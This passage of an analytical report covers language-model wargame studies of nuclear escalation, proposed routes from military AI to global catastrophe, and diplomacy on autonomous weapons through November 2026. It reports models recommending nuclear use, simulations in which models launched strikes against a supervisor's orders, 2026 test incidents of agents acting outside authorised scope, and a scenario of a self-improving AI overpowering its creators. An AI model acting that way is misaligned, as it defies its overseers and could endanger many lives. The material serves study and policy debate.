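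All five answers to a crisis prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and in 24 per cent of cases the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear advice. An officer who wanted a particular recommendation could therefore keep asking until the model gave it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on crisis prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

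The advice also depended on which country was asking. On average the models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear strategies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a good adviser would take that into account.

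GPT-5.2 took part in both of the 2026 studies, so they can be compared. If it had chosen nuclear use on 2 per cent of its turns in Payne's games, it would have done so at least once in about 20 per cent of games of 11 turns, the average length with a deadline. It actually did so in all eight. The number of turns therefore explains only a small part of the difference, and much of the rest probably comes from how the game was set up.

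### Why the models might escalate

Rivera and colleagues suspected that models escalate because of the text they learn from. Scholars of international relations write much more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, so a model may have more examples of escalation to imitate. Nobody has tested this directly by training similar models on different texts. Later training also matters, since the finished GPT-4 ordered no nuclear strikes and the raw version ordered many. The comparison is imperfect because the raw version also received a shorter account of earlier events.

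A game's rules can also reward escalation. In Payne's game, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory, so conceding usually meant losing it. The instructions also favoured escalation. In one scenario, Payne told each leader that backing down would make allies defect. In another, he told them that the side that hesitated "faces total annihilation" and that success required decisive nuclear action. A model that escalated after reading this was arguably following its instructions. Payne did not run a version that rewarded compromise, so his results cannot show how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules and instructions.

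Other studies did vary the instructions. When Rivera and colleagues removed the countries' goals, which often conflicted, GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions, but GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did not change significantly. When Jensen and colleagues added statements that the country's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, the share of nuclear answers rose by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and four each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant effect.

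In the Taiwan game, Lamparth and colleagues told the teams to put American lives first, the ships second and avoiding escalation third. Adding these priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese boats, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. The model may have given most weight to protecting American lives, although the experiment could not confirm this.

Payne suggests that fear helps to keep human leaders from using nuclear weapons. A program has no family in the target area, so language models might escalate because they have nothing to lose. The only direct test does not support the simplest version of this idea, which is that models escalate because they think no one will be hurt. Rivera and colleagues normally told the models that their actions would have real consequences. When they said instead that it was only a simulation and that no one could be hurt, GPT-3.5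 may have become less violent, and the other models showed no significant change. The test provides little evidence about how fear affects people, however, because telling a program that the consequences are real does not give it anything to lose.

The list of permitted actions affects the models' answers more clearly. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. The models picked it in 19 per cent of crisis answers and 39 per cent of the others. In arms control, where the only original options were to cooperate or refuse, they picked it 14 times out of 24, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. This makes it hard to interpret the finding that GLM and Gemini had refused to cooperate about 70 per cent of the time.

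A better list of options would not solve every problem. Most of the alternatives that models proposed were close to an existing option, and the models' advice still varied widely when Shrivastava and colleagues gave them no list. The models also did not choose at random. Two of the five crisis options were nuclear, so random choice would have produced a nuclear answer 40 per cent of the time, far more often than any model gave one.

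### What the games can show about a real crisis

People escalate in wargames too. Proud Prophet, a secret American game in 1983 that used real war plans, escalated into general nuclear war. But the political scientist Reid Pauly studied the records of earlier Cold War games and found that senior American players were usually reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Human behaviour in games varies so much that a high rate of escalation by a model means little unless people have played the same game. Of the studies described here, only the one by Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison, and the models it tested are now old.

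Payne, like Rivera and colleagues, let models make the decisions rather than advise people, though he writes that nobody proposes giving them control of nuclear decisions. In practice, a model would more likely draft options for a staff officer, who could reject a foolish one but might also accept it because of automation bias or use it to support a decision already made. None of these experiments gave the models' advice to human decision-makers and measured whether it changed what they did. This is the most important gap in the research because armed forces already use language models for analysis and planning.

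A good test would examine the system that an armed force plans to use, including its instructions, documents and software tools. Officers would face the same crises with and without its advice, and in some of the crises compromise would lead to a better outcome. The testers would also follow practices that Jensen and colleagues recommend, such as repeating every question, shuffling the options and changing the country. They could also stop a game just before a serious escalation, as Rivera and colleagues suggest, and rerun that moment many times to see whether the model always makes the same choice.

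Testing for rare disasters would take a very large number of simulated games. Claude 2.0 ordered no nuclear strikes in 30 games, but at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could still be almost 10 per cent per game. To show that the rate was below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 games without a strike, and the result would apply only to similar crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no existing method can verify whether an advanced model's military decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation. It also describes simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. If that happened in a real system, telling the model to wait for human approval would not be enough, and engineers would have to make sure that it had no way to send a launch order.

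### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the United States and China had said this together. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022, to keep people in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, India and Pakistan, have now made some statement of this kind. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons.

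In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and communications. It called for human control and oversight. More than 100 countries voted for it, but the United States and Russia voted against. Both had already accepted the principle of human control, so they were not necessarily voting against that principle. Neither the resolution nor the two governments' statements accepting human control are legally binding.

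The pledges are easy to make partly because no government is known to want a machine to decide on a nuclear launch. They are less clear about what happens before the decision. Suppose software combines satellite and radar data and reports a 97 per cent chance that an attack has begun. A president who then orders retaliation has kept control of the decision, but may have had no way to check the number, unlike the officers who dealt with the Cold War false alarms. The 2022 promise does cover "informing" a decision, but a government could claim to meet it by having an analyst approve a summary written by software.

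Planning software raises a similar problem, because a language model that helps draft a leader's options can affect the outcome by including a nuclear threat or leaving out a compromise. The pledges also do not say how many people must take part, how much they must know or how much time they should have. Even the Soviet Perimeter system, with its few isolated officers in a bunker, would probably have satisfied most of the pledges.

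Governments have no agreed way to check whether others are keeping their pledges, partly because compliance, as with autonomous weapons, depends on secret software that is easy to change. A government may even benefit from leaving its rivals unsure. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that a nuclear threat can be more believable when backed by an automated system, because the leader has less power to back down. A government that relied on this effect would have a reason to keep its pledge vague, and its rivals would have more reason to fear an accident.

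## Proposed routes from military AI to global catastrophe, 2015 to 2026

The worst known accidents with automated weapons have killed hundreds of people. Writers on catastrophic risk have proposed three ways in which a failure of military AI could kill vastly more. It could help start a nuclear war, set off an attack by enormous numbers of autonomous weapons, or leave governments unable to stop armies in which machines have replaced soldiers.

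Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) examined nuclear war and mass autonomous weapons in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people, in several regions of the world, within a few years. A million is about one in 8,000 people alive today, a much lower threshold than a tenth of humanity. A weapon could therefore cause a global catastrophe by this definition and still be far from threatening most of the world.

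### Nuclear war

Nuclear arsenals are large enough to cause a global catastrophe, so AI could lead to one just by making their use more likely. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. Smoke from burning cities could also cool the climate. By one estimate, a war with about 100 nuclear weapons would cut American and Chinese maize and wheat harvests by 20 to 40 per cent for several years and put up to two billion people at risk of starvation, although some scientists dispute the climate models.

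Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI could raise the risk:

1. AI takes over nuclear decisions. A government lets software authorise a launch, or choose the targets after a launch order. The software mistakes a harmless event for an attack, and nobody has the time or authority to overrule it.
2. AI leaves people less time to decide. Faster forces put leaders under pressure to act before they have checked a warning. This could happen even if the rival's AI does not work, as long as leaders believe that it does.
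3. AI fails in something that nuclear forces depend on, such as the electricity grid, an intelligence system or the vehicles that carry warheads. The failure then spreads to the nuclear forces, although they may contain no AI themselves.
4. AI corrupts the information that leaders rely on. During a crisis, fabricated messages or video persuade one government that another is about to attack. A third party might do this deliberately to make two rivals fight, which strategists call catalytic escalation.
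5. AI helps an intruder to break into military computers. The intruder may interfere with nuclear command directly. Even one who meant only to disrupt conventional forces may enter a network that also carries nuclear orders, and the victim may conclude that a nuclear attack has begun.
6. AI makes nuclear forces easier to find. If autonomous vessels can follow missile submarines, their owner may be tempted to destroy the submarines in a surprise attack. The other side, fearing this, has a reason to fire first.

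Of the six routes, only automated launch requires a government to let a machine decide, and it seems the least likely today. Maas and colleagues found that few states had any serious interest in it. They also mention that engineers lack enough reliable images of targets such as mobile missile launchers to train the software. The pledges of human control that nuclear-armed states have made since 2022 mainly address this danger and do much less about the other five.

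Intrusion into military computers has become more plausible. In 2023, Maas and colleagues knew of no evidence that states were systematically using AI-enabled cyber weapons. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, AI agents can now find vulnerabilities, write the code to exploit them and carry out an intrusion with very little human help. AI can also help defenders find the same vulnerabilities first. Outsiders cannot tell how well nuclear command systems would resist such an intrusion.

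For any of the six to end in a global catastrophe, several conditions would have to hold together.

| Condition | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI affects nuclear forces or what leaders believe about them | Probably holds to some extent, because armed forces use AI for intelligence and planning, but governments keep its role in nuclear command secret |
| Nuclear-armed states are in a serious crisis | Holds from time to time, as in the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 |
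| AI gives a leader a reason, real or mistaken, to use nuclear weapons | Conjecture for AI, although older computers and satellites reported attacks that were not happening |
| Nobody corrects the mistake or talks the leader out of it | Conjecture, since people caught every known false alarm in time |
| The first use leads to a large exchange | Conjecture, since no two states have ever fought a nuclear war with each other |

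Governments can influence several of these conditions. Keeping missiles ready for immediate launch leaves a state less time to discover an error. Maas and colleagues also point to old command systems that may interact badly with new software, governments' willingness to deploy AI before it is ready, and whether rivals talk to each other. AI could also reduce the danger, for example by helping a duty officer recognise a false alarm sooner. Nobody has measured whether AI raises or lowers nuclear risk overall.

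### Very large numbers of autonomous weapons

Some campaigners regard swarms of small armed drones as weapons of mass destruction. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, an essay on an online forum, argues that certain autonomous weapons are "scalable", meaning that a state could kill more people simply by building more of them. It adds that first use and accidental escalation might be more likely with such weapons than with nuclear weapons.

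Maas and colleagues doubted that swarms could cause a global catastrophe in the near future. A 2019 forecast put worldwide purchases of attack drones at only about 2,000 over the following decade. Factories could make very small drones in far greater numbers, but these have little power, range or room for a weapon. Larger drones can carry more explosive, but the supply of explosive then becomes the limit.

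States also have little reason to build swarms for this purpose. Those with nuclear weapons can already do far more damage, because even a very destructive swarm would be comparable to the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki rather than to a modern hydrogen bomb. Maas and colleagues thought swarms were somewhat less attractive on cost alone than most existing weapons of mass destruction. They also thought a terrorist group would struggle to reach a global scale or to prepare for it unnoticed.

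The war in Ukraine has overtaken the production forecast. Ukraine's government says the country made about two million drones in 2024, so a state at war can build millions a year. But the war also shows that drones in these numbers fall far short of killing on a global scale. Both armies have used millions of them, and most estimates put deaths from all weapons in the hundreds of thousands. Many drones miss, and soldiers scatter, take cover and jam the signals. If one drone in four killed one person and the rest killed no one, it would take four million drones to kill a million people, and more than three billion to kill a tenth of humanity.

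Alexey Turchin, a writer on existential risk, set out the conditions for a catastrophe of this kind in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018). As Maas and colleagues report them, there are four:

- Artificial general intelligence arrives late, compared with progress in narrower AI and in manufacturing. Forecasters disagree widely about when it will arrive.
- Drones become extremely cheap, at less than a dollar each. The attack drones in Ukraine cost hundreds of dollars.
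- Defences against drones fall behind. This changes from month to month, since jamming still stops many drones while on-board tracking defeats some of the jamming.
- Armed forces around the world accept swarms as a strategic weapon for attack. No government has publicly adopted such a policy.

Even then, Turchin thought swarms were unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, though they could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war.

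An attack on this scale would also normally be deliberate. For it to happen by accident, a fault or a mistaken order would have to launch millions of weapons, and nobody could stop them in time. Turchin and David Denkenberger, who studies global disasters, have considered command errors in autonomous armies. According to Maas and colleagues, the pair expected such errors to cause widespread instability rather than a global catastrophe.

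The barriers could weaken if rival powers came to see swarms as decisive. In 2020 the US Navy was already discussing how to deal with attacks by up to a million drones, and states have often spent huge sums on weapons they considered essential. Maas and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the near term. They also think researchers have paid too little attention to the use of autonomous weapons for mass repression or genocide, where the harm would be intended.

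### Armies that nobody can call off

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes ways in which AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all people. It presents its scenarios as possibilities to avoid, not as forecasts. In one scenario, automation in mines, farms and factories makes countries less dependent on each other's trade, so they have less to lose from a war and prepare for one. Drones replace soldiers to save lives and money. People direct the drones at first, but only software can coordinate fleets of tens of millions, so it takes over almost all control.

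Governments then program "red lines" into their fleets, which attack automatically if an opponent crosses one. Leaders who want to look tough in negotiations tighten these rules. When a fleet does counterattack, it does so too strongly and crosses one of the opponent's own red lines, which sets off a larger response. The process is hard to reverse in practice, and leaders who try look weak to their own people. More automated conflicts follow, until a global war kills almost everyone.

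Critch and Tsimerman classify this scenario as intentional, because the fleets are meant to kill some people. They compare the classification to a legal rule under which a murderer who also kills bystanders is guilty of murdering them too. But no government in the scenario chooses to destroy humanity, so that outcome is still unintended.

The exchange of ever larger attacks resembles a flash war, but it has to last much longer. Armies usually stop when they run out of ammunition or of people to supply them. The scenario therefore depends on automated mines and factories, which let the machines keep fighting while the population dies. Critch and Tsimerman do not say which weapons kill most of the victims. If nuclear weapons do, the scenario is another route to nuclear war.

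Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, offer a way to describe what the leaders in such a scenario have lost. They define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. It requires four things, and a government that relies on automated border forces could lose any of them:

- It must be able to set goals and change them. A president who cannot order a withdrawal without losing office has partly lost this ability.
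- It needs a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. False reports from the border would break the cycle at the start.
- It needs enough capacity to deal with whatever happens. Ten officers who can each review one incident an hour will lose track if there are a thousand.
- The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. Software told to defend every kilometre of the border may start a war that the government wanted to avoid.

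Control in this sense depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level. A government could lose control of a war even if every drone commander had full control of his unit. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it, and Chin and colleagues argue that this can happen with AI far below the level of superintelligence. Their definition is so broad that it also covers wars that governments lost control of centuries ago. It helps to explain how automated forces could become unmanageable, but it gives no reason to think a catastrophe is more likely.

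| Condition | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Machines do most of the fighting | Partly holds in Ukraine, where drones are among the main weapons but both armies still need very large numbers of soldiers |
| Software decides when to attack and how far to escalate | Holds only for limited tasks, such as defending a ship against missiles |
| Automatic responses provoke larger ones | Possible in mathematical models, but no known battle has shown it |
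| Leaders cannot stop their forces, or will not | Conjecture for a whole army, although operators may be unable to recall some individual weapons |
| The forces can repair, rearm and power themselves | Does not hold |

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, proposed a different mechanism, in which the AI has its own reason to fight. An AI whose goals had no limit in space or time would achieve them more easily if nobody could interfere, so it would have a reason to overpower its creators, governments, other research teams and rival AIs, even if its original goal was to help people. Turchin and Denkenberger also expected military projects to have an early advantage over AIs that did not cooperate with people. They thought a war might be more violent if the AI was only slightly stronger than its opponents, because it could not defeat them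 quickly.

Turchin and Denkenberger supposed that two AIs, each with unlimited goals and able to improve itself rapidly, could appear almost together. They calculated that if 1,000 teams each succeeded at a random moment in the same year, about eight hours would separate the first success from the second. They acknowledged that most real teams were working on narrower kinds of AI. The argument depends on a kind of AI that nobody has built. The tracking software in an attack drone only guides it to its target. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that different catastrophes dominate at different levels of AI capability, so today's drones provide little evidence about this scenario.

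In 2026, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute reported incidents in which AI agents under test acted outside their authorised scope. The incidents are relevant to weapons because they show that an agent may pursue its task by means that nobody approved, and that the barriers around a test can fail. Armed forces already use similar models for analysis and planning. But the agents in these incidents worked on computer networks and did not control weapons, and most autonomous weapons run much simpler software with a fixed task. People also discovered what the agents had done and could shut them down, which might be harder in a war.

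### Wars between smaller powers

Most research on AI and war is about the great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, published in August 2026, examines whether the catastrophic risk from other wars, including civil and proxy wars, could be within a factor of ten of the risk from great-power war. These other wars are common. Researchers counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since their records began in 1946.

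These wars might make armies more likely to deploy AI that they cannot properly control. Besides the pressure to hurry, the paper describes how a long war can wear down a government. Money runs short, officials die or leave, and AI begins to fill their jobs in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. A faulty system would then have more information and authority, with fewer people to supervise it.

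Outsiders might also find it hard to intervene. They may not be able to see what is happening inside a war zone, or to tell whether an AI system or a human enemy caused the damage. Even if they could, perhaps nobody would have both the legal authority and the safe access needed to shut the system down. Failures would be even harder to trace if they arose from interactions between several armies' systems.

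The paper presents this as its most speculative argument and gives no numbers for it. Smaller powers would first need AI capable enough to escape control, which they might get from openly released models or a larger ally. The effect could also be the opposite, since AI might strengthen a weak government by improving its records, and satellite images have made war zones easier to observe. It is also unclear whether a small war would add much to the pressure that ordinary competition in AI already creates.

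There is better evidence that small wars can draw in great powers. The paper estimates this risk by multiplying four quantities: the number of dangerous small wars, the chance that great powers join opposite sides, the chance that their involvement escalates, and the chance that diplomacy fails. Suppose there are four such wars in a decade, great powers take opposite sides in 25 per cent of them, 20 per cent of those escalate, and diplomacy fails 5 per cent of the time. The expected number of great-power wars is then 0.01 per decade, or one in a thousand years. If AI-made disinformation and faster weapons raised diplomacy's failure rate to 10 per cent, the risk would double.

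These figures are only illustrative, but they show why the Cold War is not very reassuring, according to the paper. The United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides in many wars without fighting a full-scale war against each other. The paper attributes this to successful crisis management, which depended on direct communication and on leaders having hours to decide. If AI weakened either, the same number of small wars would be more dangerous.

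### The case for doubt

Armed forces have strong reasons to keep control of their weapons. A general who cannot stop his drones may lose his own troops to them, and a president cannot offer a ceasefire if the machines will keep attacking. Maas and colleagues note that new technologies are often fragile at first and that well-publicised failures can make armies less enthusiastic about them. They also cite Michael Horowitz's view that most military uses of AI will be in areas such as logistics and training, far from the battlefield. This has become less true since he wrote it in 2020, but most steps in the scenarios above still require officers to accept risks they have often refused.

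Commanders do not always refuse to give up control, as the US Army's routine use of Patriot's automatic mode and the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 show. They can value control and still give up some of it when they think the alternative is defeat.

Sceptics can also point out that no incident has come near the scale of a global catastrophe. The missile strike on Iran Air flight 655 killed 290 people, and a million deaths would be more than 3,000 times as many. But the absence of a catastrophe so far is, by itself, weak evidence about very rare events. Even if an accidental nuclear war had a 3.6 per cent chance of happening each year, there would be about a one in 20 chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without one.

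The absence of medium-sized disasters is more informative. If failures of automated weapons escalated easily, some should have killed thousands of people by now, but there is no public record of one that did. This is a good reason to doubt the scenarios about swarms and automated armies, whose failures could be of any size. It is less reassuring about nuclear weapons, because a single mistaken launch could kill hundreds of thousands of people without any smaller accident happening first.

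## Attempts to limit autonomous weapons, 2009 to 2026

Campaigners began asking for limits on autonomous weapons when most military robots were still remotely controlled, which is when Collingridge would have expected limits to be easiest to impose. In September 2009 the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in Sheffield, England. They wanted to ban armed autonomous machines, limit the range of remotely controlled ones, and prohibit uncrewed vehicles from carrying nuclear weapons.

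Larger organisations soon took up the idea. In 2013 a coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, began calling for a ban on developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2018). The coalition has since narrowed its demand. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), it now wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Those rules could still allow a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

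Governments began informal talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts first met in 2017. Klare (2018) reported in *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* that the United States and Russia blocked a move towards binding limits in 2018. Britain, India and Israel were also among the opponents at the convention's 2021 review conference, according to Kahn (2021) in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*. In 2023 members gave the experts three more years to draft "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether to adopt one.

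### How one state can stop the rest

CCW members decide by consensus. The chair proposes a text and asks whether anyone objects, and a single objection stops it. A state that dislikes a new protocol can decline to join it, but it can also object and prevent the other 127 members from adopting it. If each of the 128 members independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, a proposal would pass only about 28 per cent of the time. Drafters therefore tend to weaken a text until no member dislikes it enough to object.

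The consensus rule covers procedure as well as substance, so a state can delay a meeting without arguing about weapons. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted what observers could do. Delegates had to meet informally instead, according to Varella (2024), *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. The following year's annual meeting skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

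A good argument for consensus is that it keeps the countries that build these weapons in the negotiations. In a forum that decides by majority vote, other countries could outvote Russia and the United States but could not make them comply with the result. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, South Africa wanted treaty negotiations but warned against moving them to another forum, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. South Korea and Japan also stressed the value of including the major military powers.

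### Votes in New York and voluntary promises

Supporters of a treaty turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass resolutions but they are not binding. In November 2023 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) lists the opponents as Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia, with China and Israel among the eight that abstained. According to the UN's official record, Russia's delegate said the resolution was meant to undermine the expert group in Geneva.

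The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York open to every state. The 2025 resolution, quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), warned of an arms race, miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts, so its concerns included unintended war as well as unlawful killing. Committee votes in favour fell from 164 in 2023 to 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025, then recovered to 163 in October 2026. Support has been broad from the start but has not grown. The requests have become stronger, and the 2026 resolution called for states to negotiate an instrument.

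A vote for a resolution is also a weak guide to what a government would sign. In November 2026 WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that at least 50 states wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reported that Stop Killer Robots had counted 130 states in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. The figures differ partly because it is easier to favour a treaty in principle than to demand one by a certain date.

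Some governments preferred voluntary promises. In 2023 the United States issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 states eventually endorsed. Under the declaration, armed forces should test their systems thoroughly, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch them off. Russia and China did not join. The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of conferences on responsible military AI, where about 60 states supported a similar declaration in 2024. At the third conference, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed that year's declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

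Governments can agree on such promises quickly because they don't require ratification, but a new administration can drop them just as quickly. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* notes that the United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025.

### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group finished its work in early September 2026 and adopted its report by consensus. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting that the group had agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, on the need for human judgement and control, on measures to reduce risk, and on accountability. It had also agreed that users must be able to understand a weapon's likely effects.

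The agreement required concessions, and Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays a Guardian report on the November conference, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the September text and removed a requirement that a person verify AI-identified military targets before a strike. Verification was already a practical problem, because six months earlier reviewers had failed to catch an old database entry before the attack on the school in Minab.

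The review conference, which meets every five years, then had to decide what to do with the text. It opened on 16 November with several proposals.

| Proposed by | Time allowed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | One year | Binding |
| The conference's chair | Two years | Binding |
| Britain, France and Germany | Not reported | Left open |
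| The United States | Five years | Guidelines only |
| **Agreed on 21 November** | **Two years** | **Left open** |

Reports disagree about France and Germany's position. WGCU lists them among the states demanding binding rules, while The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* reports that they joined Britain in leaving the question open. The second account is probably right, because France had said in September that it could accept either kind of mandate if everyone agreed.

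Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported Russia, according to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, but the chair still had to adjourn. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia stalled deliberately throughout the week, while the American delegation looked for a compromise. China and Iran said they supported a new protocol or were open to one.

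The talks ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". Under the final mandate, the expert group must "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years and recommend whether it should be binding.

Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and told reporters a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn, who runs the advocacy group Lex International, said governments had put off the problem for another two years, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

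Nakamitsu has a point, because earlier mandates required only discussion or elements of a possible text, and the United States had wanted five years instead of two. But the group still works by consensus, so any state that refused to negotiate a treaty in 2026 can block one in 2028. The US Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating in October 2027, before the group has to finish.

### The case against a treaty

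One objection is that nobody can define the weapons properly, because a definition would either ban ship defences that have worked for decades or be so narrow that it banned only machines that do not exist. The September text weakens this objection, since the United States itself praised its description of autonomous weapons as flexible and clear. The difficulty may return when states have to decide which of those weapons to prohibit. Italy welcomed the description partly because it was broad enough to refine later.

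Verification is a harder problem, because a government could install illegal software on its drones on the first day of a war. A state that kept its promise might then lose to one that cheated. Supporters of limits reply that most of the laws of war have no inspectors either. Armies follow them through training, legal advice and investigations after something goes wrong, and many see an advantage in rules that also protect their own people. These methods work less well when cheating could decide a war. The Soviet Union, for example, expanded its biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned such weapons but had no inspections.

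Opponents of new limits also see military and humanitarian benefits in autonomous weapons. Washington has pointed to greater precision, according to Cyprus Mail's *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and India warned against stigmatising new technology. A country whose drones lose their radio links in every attack also has a reason to want autonomy to remain available. But most of the proposed rules would still allow on-board tracking, because the pilot selects the target. There is also little evidence that fully autonomous weapons would spare civilians.

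The last argument is that existing law is enough. Armed forces must already distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues, however, that users will probably not know what such a weapon will hit. Without that knowledge, a commander can hardly judge whether an attack is proportionate. The law also protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and Georgia Haines, an ICRC legal adviser, told WGCU that current technology cannot interpret such situations as a person can.

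The ICRC's answer is persuasive about individual attacks, but neither existing law nor the proposed bans would do much to prevent a flash war. Two fleets of uncrewed boats could sink each other without killing a civilian or targeting a person, and every shot might be lawful. A rule requiring users to understand a weapon's effects would help more, although users still could not predict how an enemy's software would respond.

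### Blinding lasers and landmines

In October 1995 CCW members agreed on a protocol banning lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies had hardly used such weapons, but the United States had several laser projects that could injure eyes, and a Chinese company was offering a portable blinding laser for sale. The Pentagon cancelled one of its laser systems that month. The ban is narrow, since armies may still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs, damage sensors or dazzle people temporarily. There have been isolated reports of eye injuries since then, but no army is known to have adopted blinding lasers as a regular weapon.

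Governments acted on landmines only after armies had laid tens of millions of them. In 1996 states tightened the rules on mines in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but they could not adopt a ban because that required consensus. That October Canada invited willing governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and 122 did so in December 1997. More than 160 states eventually joined.

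The Ottawa treaty worked well for about two decades. Its members destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade almost disappeared. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. Even the United States, which never joined, stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stocks.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, several of its neighbours decided they needed anti-personnel mines again. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Russia had never joined and has laid very large numbers of mines in Ukraine. The United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

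| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use before a ban | Very little | Widespread | Decades in air defence, but limited against other targets |
| Military value | Low | High for defending a long border | High and rising |
| What an outsider can check | Eye injuries and the design of the laser | Stockpiles and mines in the ground | The hardware, but rarely the software |

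The laser ban's success may have had little to do with timing, because it covered a weapon that armies could easily do without. The two cases may therefore be weaker evidence for acting early than they first appear. An older case suggests that early action is not enough. In 1899, before aeroplanes existed, governments meeting at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Several great powers declined to renew it in 1907, and aircraft bombed cities in the First World War.

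Autonomous weapons are useful to armies, as mines are. It is too late to prevent automated air defence, and few governments want to. It may still be possible to ban machines that hunt people, or fleets that retaliate without orders, because no army is known to depend on them yet. Blinding lasers were banned at a somewhat similar stage. A ban would need to include states such as Russia, some of which might refuse to join or might leave under pressure. Even so, the Ottawa treaty on landmines saved many lives before some members began to withdraw, and a limit on autonomous weapons that lasted 20 years would be valuable if the technology became safer in that time.

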